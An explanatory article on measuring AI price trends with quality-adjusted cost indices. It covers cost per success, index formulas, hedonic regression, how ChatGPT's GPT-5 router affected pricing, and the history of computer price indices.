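# Measuring Frontier AI Progress with Quality-Adjusted Cost Indices

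## What a quality-adjusted cost index is

A quality-adjusted cost index tracks what a fixed level of quality costs over time, even as the products on sale change. Government statisticians compile such indices for goods like computers, where a new machine often costs about as much as the old one but does more. In June 2026, the economics blog Conversable Economist explained how to read one, using the US consumer price index for computers, which fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018. The fall means that a machine with the characteristics of a standard 2005 computer would have cost about three quarters less in 2018, though few people wanted one by then. The amount shoppers spent on a computer did not fall by three quarters.

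For AI, the product is text that a language model reads and writes for a customer. Providers charge by the token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word, and post a list price (the price before discounts), usually in dollars per million tokens. List prices are easy to follow, but each release also changes what the model can do, how many tokens it writes to reach an answer, and how fast and reliably it responds. Researchers have corrected for these changes in several ways, and their estimates of how fast prices fall range from a few per cent a year to more than tenfold a year. Much of that spread comes from what each chose to hold constant. The rate of decline matters to people who compile inflation figures, and also to people who want to know when a dangerous capability, such as carrying out a cyberattack, will become affordable on a small budget.

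### A dearer model that succeeds more often

A hypothetical Model A costs $10 per million tokens, uses 10,000 tokens on a typical task and succeeds 60% of the time. Its successor, Model B, costs $12 per million tokens, uses 30,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time. Has AI become cheaper?

Per token it has become 20% dearer. Per attempt the rise is much steeper, from $0.10 to $0.36. But a buyer wants successes, so the sensible next step is to divide by the success rate:

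cost per success = (price per token × tokens per attempt) ÷ probability of success

That gives $0.17 for A and $0.40 for B. The success rate went up by half while the token count tripled, so each finished task costs 2.4 times as much as before.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives this ratio from the economic theory of production. If each attempt costs C and independently succeeds with probability R, a buyer needs 1/R attempts on average to get the first success, so the expected total cost is C/R. For a model that never succeeds, the cost is infinite. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses the same ratio but counts only output tokens, and expresses it in dollars per million correct answers.

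The example is fairly realistic. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports results for one small model, Qwen-4B, with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, its accuracy was 77.1% and it used an average of 8,728 tokens. Without reasoning, its accuracy was 53.0% and it used 1,943. That works out to about 11,300 tokens per correct answer with reasoning and 3,700 without, so at the same price per token, a correct answer cost about three times as much with reasoning. In the reasoning runs that *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) covers, the tokens a model wrote before its answer made up a median of 94.7% of the cost. Models also divide text into tokens differently. In *Switchcraft* (2026), the model Qwen-3.5-9B split the same prompts into about twice as many tokens as OpenAI's GPT models did.

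Cost per success has its own weakness, because the formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the buyer can tell a good answer from a bad one for free. Under those assumptions, up to three tries with A succeed 94% of the time at an average cost of about 16 cents, which beats B on both counts. Real failures are less independent. In the extreme case, A always solves six tasks in ten and never solves the other four, so a second try never helps. Checking also costs money. If each failed attempt costs the buyer F dollars in checking and cleaning up, the cost per success is (C + (1 − R) × F) ÷ R, and B becomes cheaper than A once F passes 42 cents, or about 25 seconds of somebody's time at $60 an hour.

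The ranking of models also depends on the task. Erol and colleagues estimated success rates for each problem and capped its cost at what a human expert would charge. On two-digit addition, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B cost $0.000048 per problem, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $0.019, about 400 times as much. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, o1 was cheaper, at $2.85 per problem compared with $15.33 for Llama.

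The standard method of statistical agencies, the matched-model index, gives another answer for A and B. It compares only products that have a price in both periods, so a new product counts from its second period on. A costs $10 both before and after B's release, and B is left out because it has no earlier price. A month later B is included, but its price is still $12. The index therefore shows no change and never captures the 20% step from A to B. In effect, the method treats the whole step as payment for better quality. Matsumoto and Stockburger (2025), of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, warn in *Measurement Issues in Consumer Price Indexes* that producers often change prices when they bring out a new version, and that an index misses this change if it treats the new version as an unrelated product.

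### Averaging many prices

Real indices cover many products and can average their price changes in more than one way. These averages use price relatives. A price relative is a product's price in the current period divided by its price in the base period. Suppose two models are on sale in both the base month and the current month. One stays at $10 per million tokens, and its sales fall from 8 million tokens to 6 million. The other drops from $4 to $2, and its sales rise from 5 million tokens to 20 million. The price relatives are 1 and 0.5, and buyers spend a total of $100 in each month.

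*Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (Diewert and Shimizu, 2025) sets out the main formulas. Below, p is a price, q is a quantity, s is a product's share of total spending, and N is the number of products. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the base and current periods.

| Index | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Jevons | (product of all p₁/p₀)^(1/N) | 0.707 |
| Laspeyres | Σp₁q₀ ÷ Σp₀q₀ | 0.900 |
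| Paasche | Σp₁q₁ ÷ Σp₀q₁ | 0.714 |
| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | 0.802 |
| Törnqvist | exp[Σ ½(s₀ + s₁) × ln(p₁/p₀)] | 0.812 |

The same two price changes therefore amount to a fall of between 10% and 29%, depending on which basket of purchases is used. The Laspeyres index uses the old basket, so it doesn't account for buyers switching to the cheaper model. The Paasche index uses the new basket, as if buyers had always wanted that much of the cheaper model. Diewert and Shimizu regard the two indices as equally plausible, which is the argument for averaging them. The Fisher index is their geometric mean.

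The index uses a geometric mean because an index calculated backwards in time should give the reciprocal of the forward result, a requirement called the time reversal test. The plain arithmetic average of price relatives fails this test. In the example, it gives 0.75 forwards and 1.5 backwards, which multiply to 1.125, so it shows 12.5% inflation even after prices return to their original levels. The Jevons index passes because it averages the logarithms of the price relatives, but it gives every product the same weight. In the example, a model with a fifth of the initial spending lowers the index to 0.707. The Törnqvist index also averages logarithms, but weights each one by the product's average share of spending.

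The Fisher and Törnqvist indices usually give similar results, as they do here. Both match the true change in the cost of living for buyers whose preferences follow certain flexible mathematical forms, and economists generally favour them when the data allow. Diewert led the drafting of the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), the international reference on the theory.

Both formulas need data on current spending, which are often late or missing. According to Matsumoto and Stockburger, this is why the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its final Törnqvist index 11 to 13 months late. The problem is worse for AI. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found no public spending weights for the whole period under study and left all the main indices unweighted. As a result, a model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as the most popular one.

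Products also come and go, so statisticians rarely compare distant periods directly. Instead, they build a chained index by multiplying indices over shorter periods. For example, the index from January to March is the index from January to February times the index from February to March. Chaining lets the compiler update products and weights at each link, but it risks chain drift, in which errors accumulate and the index can fail to return to its starting value even when every price does. Chaining brings B into the index a month after its release, but it doesn't account for the change from A to B.

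### Taking quality out of the price

A hedonic regression tackles that step head on. It estimates how much the market charges for quality, and the analyst then subtracts that amount from the observed price change. The most common version for AI is the time-dummy regression:

ln p = a + b·θ + δ_t

Here p is a model's price and θ is its capability, a single number that researchers estimate from the model's scores on many benchmarks. The coefficient b measures how much the log price rises with each extra unit of capability. The term δ_t is a separate constant for each period t, and its movement is the price change at constant capability. Averaging the equation over the models on sale in each of two periods, as Zhu does, shows what the regression subtracts:

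change in δ = change in average ln p − b × change in average θ

When B replaces A, the price rises from $10 to $12 per million tokens, or 0.18 in logs. If B is one unit more capable and b is 0.6, the quality-adjusted change is 0.18 − 0.60 = −0.42 in logs, a fall of 34%. At the going rate for capability, a model as good as B would have cost about $18, but B costs $12.

The 0.6 for b has to be estimated from the rest of the market. With only A and B in the data, and both on sale after the release, the regression would fit perfectly with b at 0.18 and no change in δ, the same result as the matched-model method. The course notes *The time-dummy approach* make the related point that the two methods agree when every good has a partner with the same characteristics in the other period. The 34% fall therefore depends entirely on b and the measured gain in θ. If b were 0.3, the fall would be only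 11%. A value of 0.6 is realistic, since Zhu's main estimate has a median of 0.56 per standard deviation of capability. The unit chosen for θ doesn't affect the result, because doubling the scale halves b. But if the scale drifts over time, the drift will appear in the regression as a price change.

A hedonically adjusted price rises when a new version's price goes up by more than its extra quality is worth. Matsumoto and Stockburger therefore say it is a major and common misconception that hedonic adjustment always makes prices fall faster. In *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021) found that for clothing on Amazon, their hedonic index fell only 0.98% a year, while their matched index fell 3.12%. They suspect that chain drift contributed to the gap.

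A second method, hedonic imputation, fits a separate regression in each period and uses it to estimate the missing prices, which are what A would cost after the release and what B would have cost before it. Suppose b was 0.8 before the release and 0.5 after it. At A's capability, the price fell from $10 to an imputed $7.28, or 27%. At B's capability, it fell from an imputed $22.26 to $12, or 46%. The geometric mean of the two is a fall of 37%. Silver and Heravi (2006) explain in *The Difference Between Hedonic Imputation Indexes and Time Dummy Hedonic Indexes* that the time-dummy method forces b to stay the same across the periods it compares, whereas imputation is meant to measure the change in b. They warn that the results can differ a good deal, but according to the course notes they are similar in most cases. Both can be right, because the gap depends on how far b moves and how different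 the new models are from the old, and in AI the new models are very different.

The 34% fall still isn't comparable with the 140% rise in cost per success, because the prices in the regression above are per token. B uses three times as many tokens per attempt, so an attempt costs 3.6 times as much. For the quality-adjusted price of an attempt to stay level, one extra unit of capability would have to multiply the market price by 3.6, which means a b of 1.28.

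### What a fixed capability costs, and what a fixed budget buys

Saying that AI has become cheaper can mean that the same capability costs less, or that the same money buys more capability. Economic theory makes a similar distinction. *Consumer Price Index Theory* (Diewert, 2023) starts from the least a consumer must spend to reach a given standard of living. A cost-of-living index compares prices while holding that standard constant, and the corresponding quantity index compares the standards reached while holding prices constant.

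In writing on AI, the distinction goes back to Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. They called the fall in data needed to reach a given performance the access effect, and the rise in performance from a given amount of data the performance effect. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied both terms to spending on training. Their example of the access effect is an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

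If b holds steady, the time-dummy regression can be used to answer both questions. In the example, the price of a given capability fell by 0.42 in logs, which means the same price per token now buys 0.42 ÷ 0.6 = 0.7 more units of capability.

A simpler way to track the cost of a fixed capability is to use the cost frontier, the lowest cost at which any available model reaches each level of performance. If A stays on sale after B arrives, a 60% success rate still costs 10 cents an attempt. The frontier at 90%, which no single attempt could reach before B, is now 36 cents. Erol and colleagues count every model released to date as available, so their frontier can only fall or stay the same, but the actual frontier can rise if a provider withdraws A.

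The access effect matters most for questions of risk. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and to spread as costs fall. A cost index is relevant to the spread but not to the first appearance, because until some model has a capability, the capability's cost on the frontier is infinite and there is no price trend to extrapolate.

### Log rates, percentages and "times a year"

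Published rates of price decline come in three forms, each of which can be calculated from the log rate, the annual change in the natural logarithm of a price. If a price falls at a log rate of r, each year it falls by a fraction 1 − e^(−r) and becomes e^r times cheaper, and it halves every 0.693 ÷ r years.

| Log rate of decline | Fall per year | Times cheaper per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
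| 0.07 | 7% | 1.07 | 9.9 years |
| 0.51 | 40% | 1.7 | 16 months |
| 0.69 | 50% | 2 | 12 months |
| 2.30 | 90% | 10 | 3.6 months |
| 2.56 | 92% | 13 | 3.2 months |

Percentages make fast price declines hard to tell apart. Falls of 90% and 92% a year look almost the same, yet after two years the first price is 100 times lower and the second about 156 times lower. Log changes show this difference more clearly, and unlike percentages, they can be added. The log change in cost per success from A to B is 0.182 for the token price, plus 1.099 for the extra tokens, minus 0.405 for the better success rate. The total is 0.876, which means that cost per success rose by a factor of e^0.876, or 2.4.

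We can convert a change over any period into an annual rate by dividing its natural logarithm by the number of years and exponentiating the result. The image classifier became 200 times cheaper to train in four years. The logarithm of 200 is 5.30, or 1.32 a year, so training became about 3.8 times cheaper each year, a 73% annual fall in cost. Dividing the total fall of 99.5% by four would have given a meaningless 25%.

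Annualised rates over short periods need care because AI prices tend to move in steps when new models come out. The quality-adjusted fall of 0.42 is 34% a year if B follows A by twelve months, but it annualises to 1.68, or 81% a year, if B follows by three.

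## One release that changed routing, price and speed: GPT-5 in August 2025

The comparison of Models A and B assumed that the buyer knows which model is answering. For most users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that stopped being true on 7 August 2025, when the company released GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a single system with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router, which is software that decides which model handles each request or how much reasoning to use. 9to5Mac (2025) reported that week that a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month and Pro cost $200. What subscribers got for their money changed with the release and several more times over the next year, often without a new model or a new price.

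### What GPT-5 replaced

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini as the default for signed-in users. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a document about the models' safety, lists the models that the GPT-5 name covers and matches each to a predecessor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) gives prices for the API, which other companies' software uses to call the models.

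| Older model | Successor | API price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | $1.25 / $10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | gpt-5-main-mini | none listed |
| o3 | gpt-5-thinking | $1.25 / $10 |
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | $0.25 / $2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | gpt-5-thinking-nano | $0.05 / $0.40 |
| o3 Pro | gpt-5-thinking-pro | none listed |

An index keeper could use this table to link old products to new ones, but ChatGPT used a different mapping. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, recorded that old o4-mini conversations would reopen in the main GPT-5 service. So o4-mini has two official successors, and one's output price is five times the other's.

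OpenAI charged the same price per token for GPT-5's quick model and its full reasoning model. A year earlier, the list prices would have differed. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that input tokens for reasoning models cost 83 times as much as for other models in the third quarter of 2024 and 23 times as much in the second quarter of 2025. In one quarter in between, after the release of the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, they cost only half as much as for other models. These ratios compare different models, so they also reflect differences other than reasoning. Within GPT-5, a reasoning answer costs more only because the model writes more tokens before it replies, and a list of token prices doesn't show that.

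OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning outperformed o3 while writing 50–80% fewer output tokens. At that rate, GPT-5's output would cost as much per answer as o3's only if each token cost two to five times as much. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, GPT-5 used only 22% fewer output tokens, so the break-even price ratio was 1.28. No single correction for token use fits every task. OpenAI ran its reasoning models at high reasoning effort for the launch scores, but the API's default was medium. Pairing those scores with the cost of a default request would overstate GPT-5's performance for its price.

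### The router's first year

The router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on live data, including when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct, so its behavior could change from one week to the next without a new release. Once users reached their usage limits, their queries went to mini versions of the models.

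The router failed for part of its first day. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the "autoswitcher" outage had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI was also adjusting the boundary at which the router switched between models. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025), users complained of short replies, a lack of personality and limits that ran out too quickly. They couldn't return to the older models, which disappeared from a consumer account as soon as it received GPT-5. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and promised to double their GPT-5 limits.

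Anyone who tested ChatGPT on 7 August and again two days later could have found much higher quality at the same price. A quality-adjusted index would count that as a price fall, even though the improvement came only from a repair.

OpenAI then let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. The Decoder reported that paying users could send up to 3,000 Thinking messages a week before being switched to a smaller model. OpenAI also changed the router for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The router had been sending conversations to reasoning models when users showed acute distress. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it began sending these conversations to the quicker GPT-5 Instant, which OpenAI had retrained to handle them equally well.

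Routing more questions to reasoning models was expensive. According to The Decoder, Altman said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped switching automatically to reasoning for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan. Gizmodo reported the change under the headline *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, while OpenAI told Wired that these users preferred the standard chat. Both explanations may well be right, since quick answers are cheaper to produce and people dislike waiting.

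Paying users kept the router longer. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a settings menu, as Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) shows. In August the company added a slider for reasoning effort, and on 14 September it ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons.

Free users had by then moved to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, with a "Think" button for harder questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* points out that the button only makes Luna reason for longer and doesn't call a stronger model. OpenAI objected that Luna was still better than the previous free default, and The Decoder accepted this. Default settings now determine some of the choices the router used to make. In October 2026, OpenAI noted that a preset in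 ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, might give some subscribers GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort.

### What counts as the product

An index has to follow something, and here it could follow the underlying model, the named service or the completed request.

Tracking the underlying model gives the simplest series. Developers call the reasoning model by name in the API, so ChatGPT's router didn't affect its price of $10 per million output tokens. But this series is of little use for measuring ChatGPT, where people bought access to a whole system. The model behind a name can also change. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, in both the API and ChatGPT, without changing their names.

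Households buy the named service, so a consumer price index would naturally follow ChatGPT Plus. Its price stayed at $20 a month after the release, so any change in the index would come from the quality adjustment. The price per message depended on use. A subscriber who sent all 3,000 Thinking messages allowed each week paid about 0.15 cents for each, while one who sent 100 messages a month paid 20 cents. Doubling the limit would halve the price per message only for subscribers who always reach it.

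To track completed requests, the index keeper sends the same set of requests on each date, lets the router choose the model, and records the cost and whether each answer was right. This comes closest to what people want from either product, and it's the best choice for measuring the cost of getting something done. But it requires new tests on each date, and a flat subscription has no price per request, so the keeper would have to divide the fee by an assumed level of use.

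The difference between these choices is large because of the routing mix, the share of requests that goes to each model. Suppose a quick answer takes 500 output tokens and is right 60% of the time, while a reasoning answer takes 5,000 and is right 90% of the time. At $10 per million output tokens, ignoring input, the quick answer costs 0.5 cents and the reasoning answer costs 5 cents. Suppose also that the reasoning share rises from 7% to 24%. These are Altman's figures for Plus, treated here as shares of requests for simplicity.

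| | 7% reasoning | 24% reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per request | 0.82 cents | 1.58 cents |
| Average success rate | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Cost per success | 1.31 cents | 2.35 cents |

The average cost nearly doubles, a rise of 0.66 in logs, although both models and both token prices are unchanged. If prices were falling by 40% a year, they would take almost 16 months to offset this rise.

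An index keeper who knows the mix can separate the two effects:

change in average cost = Σ(average share × change in cost) + Σ(average cost × change in share)

Each sum runs over the models, and each average is of the values at the two dates. In the example, no model's cost changes, so the whole 0.77-cent increase comes from changes in the shares.

Whether that is a price rise depends on which requests the router moved. Under the assumed success rates, the shift produces 5.1 more correct answers per 100 requests, at about 15 cents for each extra one. That is worth paying for a legal question but not for a casual one. If the router moved only questions that the quick model already answered correctly, users would pay more without getting more correct answers, and the index should rise. We can distinguish these cases by tracking a fixed set of requests, but not from averages, which don't show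 what happened to each request.

The December rollback has the opposite effect. Cutting the reasoning share from 7% to 1% lowers the average cost by 33% and the cost per success by 31%, but the success rate also falls, from 62.1% to 60.3%. Cost per success treats all successes alike, so it improves when a service spends less on hard questions and gets fewer of them right. Free users were already paying nothing, so they saw none of the saving, and an index of OpenAI's costs would diverge from an index of what its customers pay.

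### What waiting costs

A reasoning model usually takes longer to answer, and people care about that. When OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 in January 2026, the reason it gave was that users preferred faster responses. To include speed in the cost per success, add the value of the time spent waiting:

full cost per success = (C + v × t) ÷ R

As before, C is the cost of an attempt and R is its probability of success. The attempt takes t hours, and each hour of waiting costs the buyer v. The formula assumes that the buyer does nothing useful while waiting.

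Suppose Models A and B from the earlier example both generate 100 tokens a second. An attempt takes 100 seconds with A and 300 with B. If B's provider also sells a tier that is two and a half times as fast for twice the price, an attempt on that tier takes 120 seconds and costs 72 cents.

| Value of an hour's waiting | A | B, standard | B, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.17 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| $7.20 | $0.50 | $1.07 | $1.07 |
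| $60 | $2.94 | $5.96 | $3.02 |

With v at $60 an hour, tokens make up only about 7% of the full cost of B on the standard tier. The fast tier doubles the token price but cuts the full cost almost in half. With v at zero, which may be about right for an agent that works overnight, the fast tier is a waste of money. Publishing the index at several values of v is therefore safer than building one assumption into the headline figure. If B's standard tier became twice as fast at the same price, the index would stay flat for the overnight user and fall by 47% for a person at a desk with v at $60 an hour.

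A pair of tiers also reveals something about buyers. Dividing the extra cost by the time saved gives the value of time at which the tiers break even:

break-even v = (C_fast − C_standard) ÷ (t_standard − t_fast)

Here the buyer pays 36 cents more to save 180 seconds, or $7.20 per hour saved. Buyers who choose the fast tier value their time at that rate or higher, and those who stay on the standard tier value it at less. Comparing one pair of tiers therefore gives a minimum for the first group and a maximum for the second, but it doesn't give a market average.

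OpenAI's own plans allow a rougher comparison. On 29 September 2026, the company introduced Pro 500, which costs $500 a month. It is the only Pro plan with access to Ultrafast, a faster service for the GPT-6 Astra model. The next plan down costs $200. The extra $300 also buys a larger usage allowance, so $300 is the most that access to the faster service could account for. A subscriber who wants only speed and values their time at $60 an hour would need to save five hours a month, or about 14 minutes per working day, to break even. We can't calculate a price per second saved without published figures for how much faster Ultrafast is.

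### Changes the list price hides

Cached input is probably the largest omission for agents. An agent resends much of the same text at every step, and providers charge far less for text they have recently cached. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a test of everyday assistant tasks, lists the rates it used for 19 models in late 2026. The discount on cached input ranges from 80% for GLM-5.3 Flash to more than 99% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

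Their rates for two OpenAI models show what an index can miss:

| Dollars per million tokens | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 10 | 8 | −20% |
| Input written to the cache | 12.50 | 10 | −20% |
| Input read from the cache | 1 | 0.40 | −60% |
| Output | 50 | 40 | −20% |

An index built on the usual input and output prices would record a fall of 20%. The fall is 34%, from $2.65 to $1.76, for a job that reads a million tokens, 900,000 of them from the cache, writes the other 100,000 to the cache and produces 10,000 tokens of output. The software around the model also affects cost. In the same tests, an attempt with GPT-6 Astra cost $0.60 on average in one agent program and $1.94 in another, at identical token prices.

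Some prices depend on when and how a customer uses the model. In *Frontier3DBench*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) priced the work of 11 models that build 3D objects and scenes, but could give only a range for some of that work. The price varied with how long the provider kept text in the cache, whether the request came at a peak or off-peak hour, and whether the input was long enough to trigger a surcharge. They plotted the midpoint of the range. An index could do the same, but if a provider raised its peak price and cut its off-peak price by the same amount, the midpoint would not change even though office workers paid more. It would be better to price a fixed pattern of use, such as short inputs during office hours.

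A new tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, can make a model more expensive to use even if the price per token stays the same. If it splits the same page into 30% more tokens, the page costs 30% more to read. Differences of this size are possible, since Qwen's and OpenAI's token counts in *Switchcraft* differ by a factor of about two. The remedy is to keep a fixed set of texts, count their tokens with each model's tokeniser, and record the price of the texts instead of the price per token.

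A subscription's price can stay the same while the usage it includes changes. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would cut the usage included in its $200 plan for Work and for Codex, its coding agent. A month later it cancelled the cut and doubled the allowance of subscribers who were already on the lower level. Until then, some subscribers got half as much usage as others for the same $200.

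Quality can also fall without anyone announcing it. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at its Standard and Light settings, and by mistake at its Extended setting too. It restored Extended on 4 February, so for 25 days subscribers who chose that setting got less reasoning than before. Such changes can also help users. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the model that takes over when users reach their limits with a newer one that it described as more factual. Neither model appeared in the model menu.

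Koc and colleagues report that GPT-6.2 Astra passed 66.4% of attempts at high effort, 59.5% at medium and 50.5% at low. Dropping from high to medium would raise the cost per success by about 12% for a subscriber with a fixed number of messages. The increase would be smaller for an API customer, because the model would write fewer tokens. GPT-6 Astra lost only 4.2 points between high and low effort, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did slightly better at low effort. The size and direction of the effect therefore have to be measured for each model.

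### What to log at each release

For GPT-5, an index keeper's log might have looked like this.

| What to record | GPT-5 in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Exact model names, including those behind a router | gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, with mini versions as fallbacks |
| Predecessors, and whether they remain on sale | o3 and others left ChatGPT without notice; GPT-4o soon returned for Plus |
| Every posted token price, including cached input, batch, priority, peak-hour and long-context rates | $1.25 for input and $10 for output, with discounts for caching and batch jobs |
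| Subscription prices and limits | Plus $20 and Pro $200; OpenAI promised to double Plus limits within a day |
| Routing rule and routing mix | Reasoning use of 7% among free users and 24% among Plus subscribers, from Altman |
| Default effort, and the effort behind published scores | Medium in the API; high in the launch tests |
| Tokens per task, on fixed requests | 22% to 80% fewer output tokens than o3, depending on the test |
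| Token count of a fixed set of texts | The keeper has to measure it |
| Time to a finished answer | The keeper has to measure it |
| Success rate on fixed requests, with dates | The keeper has to measure it, and should discard results from 7 August |

The checks in the last three rows take the most work, and they are the ones that would have revealed the broken router or the shortened thinking time. They also need to be repeated between releases, because OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time without changing the model's name.

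An index keeper needs large samples because pass rates vary when the same test is repeated. When Koc and colleagues repeated the same 300 runs three times, the pass rate of one combination of model and agent program varied with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 85% at the 5% significance level requires about 680 independent requests in each round, which would cost about $245 with Model B at 36 cents an attempt. Sending the same requests in every round and comparing the results request by request would usually reduce the number needed.

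## Computers, chips and cloud services: where the methods come from

Statisticians faced the same problem with computers decades ago, and most of the methods now applied to AI come from that work. Hedonic regression is older. Andrew Court, an economist for the American car industry, used it in 1939 to relate car prices to features such as weight and horsepower, and Zvi Griliches revived it in 1961, also for cars. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)* lists the equivalent features of a computer, such as processor speed, memory and hard drive capacity. According to Foss, Manser and Young's *Introduction to "Price Measurements and Their Uses"* (1993), the first hedonic index in the US national accounts was probably one for single-family houses, added in 1974.

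### The 1985 computer index

Until 1985 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, assumed that computer prices never changed. If a company replaced its machine with one ten times as fast at the same price, the official figures showed no increase in computing. That year, after joint research with IBM, the Bureau introduced a hedonic index (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 1986). Its regression for mainframe processors used two quality variables, main memory and a summary measure of how fast the machine executed instructions. Similar regressions covered disk drives, printers and displays.

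When a better machine came out, the prices of older ones did not fall at once to match it, so the researchers used a regression with separate price levels for old and new technology.

The index fell 83% between 1972 and 1984, or about 14% a year (a log rate of 0.15). That is slow by AI standards but was unique among the capital goods in the accounts. Robert Gordon's *The Postwar Evolution of Computer Prices* (1987) found a fall of 19.8% a year from 1951 to 1984, a cumulative decline by a factor of almost 1,500. For personal computers, the Bureau at first used a matched-model index, which fell 16% a year. Foss and colleagues report that Berndt and Griliches estimated a fall of about 25% a year between 1982 and 1988 in a hedonic study.

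The usual rules for the producer price index, which tracks the prices that producers receive, could not have handled this well. When a product changed substantially and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had no data on what the change cost the producer, it attributed a higher price to better quality. If the new version was cheaper, it assumed quality had not changed and counted the whole difference as a price cut.

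Edward Denison, a former senior official at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, concluded that the new index "conforms to no sensible criterion". His objections appear in Denison, Hulten and colleagues' *Panel Discussion*, from a 1990 workshop. One was that the index covered what a computer could do but ignored everything else needed to run it. In his example, two new computers each do twice the work of an old one, but one needs half as much labour and the other needs twice as much. The index counts them as equal amounts of capital, although output per worker is four times as high with the first as with the second. The same problem arises in AI when two models have equal benchmark scores but one needs much more checking.

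Denison also doubted that all the extra computing was worth what the index implied. By 1988 the price of computers relative to other goods had fallen to 4% of its 1973 level, so businesses were using them for jobs that had not been worth the cost before. The index valued these jobs at the same rate as the important ones. It also fully counted features that many owners never used.

Griliches, who was on the same panel, replied that these problems weren't special to computers. He said that adjusting for the size of a disk was no different in principle from adjusting for the amount of chicory in a coffee blend, and that upholstery has a market price even though some drivers don't care about it. This is a good answer on unused features, but it doesn't address the labour example, because a regression on memory and speed contains no information about how many people a machine needs.

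### Why the weights had to change

The two men agreed that the Bureau was using the index with the wrong weights. It calculated real output by valuing every year's production at the prices of a single base year, 1982:

real output in year t = Σ p₁₉₈₂ × q_t

This works fairly well when relative prices are stable. Suppose instead that an economy spends $2 of every $100 on computers. Over five years, the quality-adjusted price of computers falls steadily by three quarters, buyers get four times as much computing for the same $2, and nothing else changes. With the same correct price index for computers, output grows by 6% at the old prices (from $100 to $106) but by only 1.5% at the new prices (from $98.50 to $100).

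Valuing output at 1982 prices greatly distorted the weight of computers in the real figures. Denison calculated that their weight was three and a third times their share of actual spending in 1988, but only a seventh of it in 1973. Foss and colleagues report that the new computer index raised measured growth in real gross national product for 1982–88 from 3.8% to 4.1% a year. Moving the base year forward would have reduced the excess weight in recent years, but it would also have changed the growth rates of every earlier year.

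In 1996 the Bureau made a chained Fisher index its main measure of real output. Each link compares two neighbouring years using the prices of both, so computers have roughly their current weight. In the example, five annual links give total growth of 2.8%.

### Chain drift

Chaining works well when prices move steadily in one direction, as computer prices did. It can go badly wrong when they bounce. Suppose good A costs 1, then 0.5 in a sale, then 1 again, while good B always costs 1. Buyers spend 50% of their money on A before the sale and 80% during it. A chained Laspeyres index weights each price change by the spending shares at the start of the link:

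link into the sale = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75

link out of the sale = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.80

Multiplying the links gives 1.35. The index shows 35% inflation even though every price is back where it began, because A had a weight of 50% when its price fell and 80% when it rose.

A chained Fisher index returns to 1 if A's spending share also goes straight back to 50%. But people often stock up during a sale and buy less afterwards. The table shows what happens if A's share drops to 20% in the month after the sale and recovers a month later.

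| Month | Price of A | Share spent on A | Chained Laspeyres | Chained Fisher | Multilateral (GEKS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.645 | 0.660 |
| 3 | 1 | 20% | 1.35 | 0.913 | 0.977 |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 1.35 | 0.913 | 1 |

The Fisher index now ends 9% too low, and later months will not correct the error. If the same sale happened every quarter, the index would lose another 9% each time.

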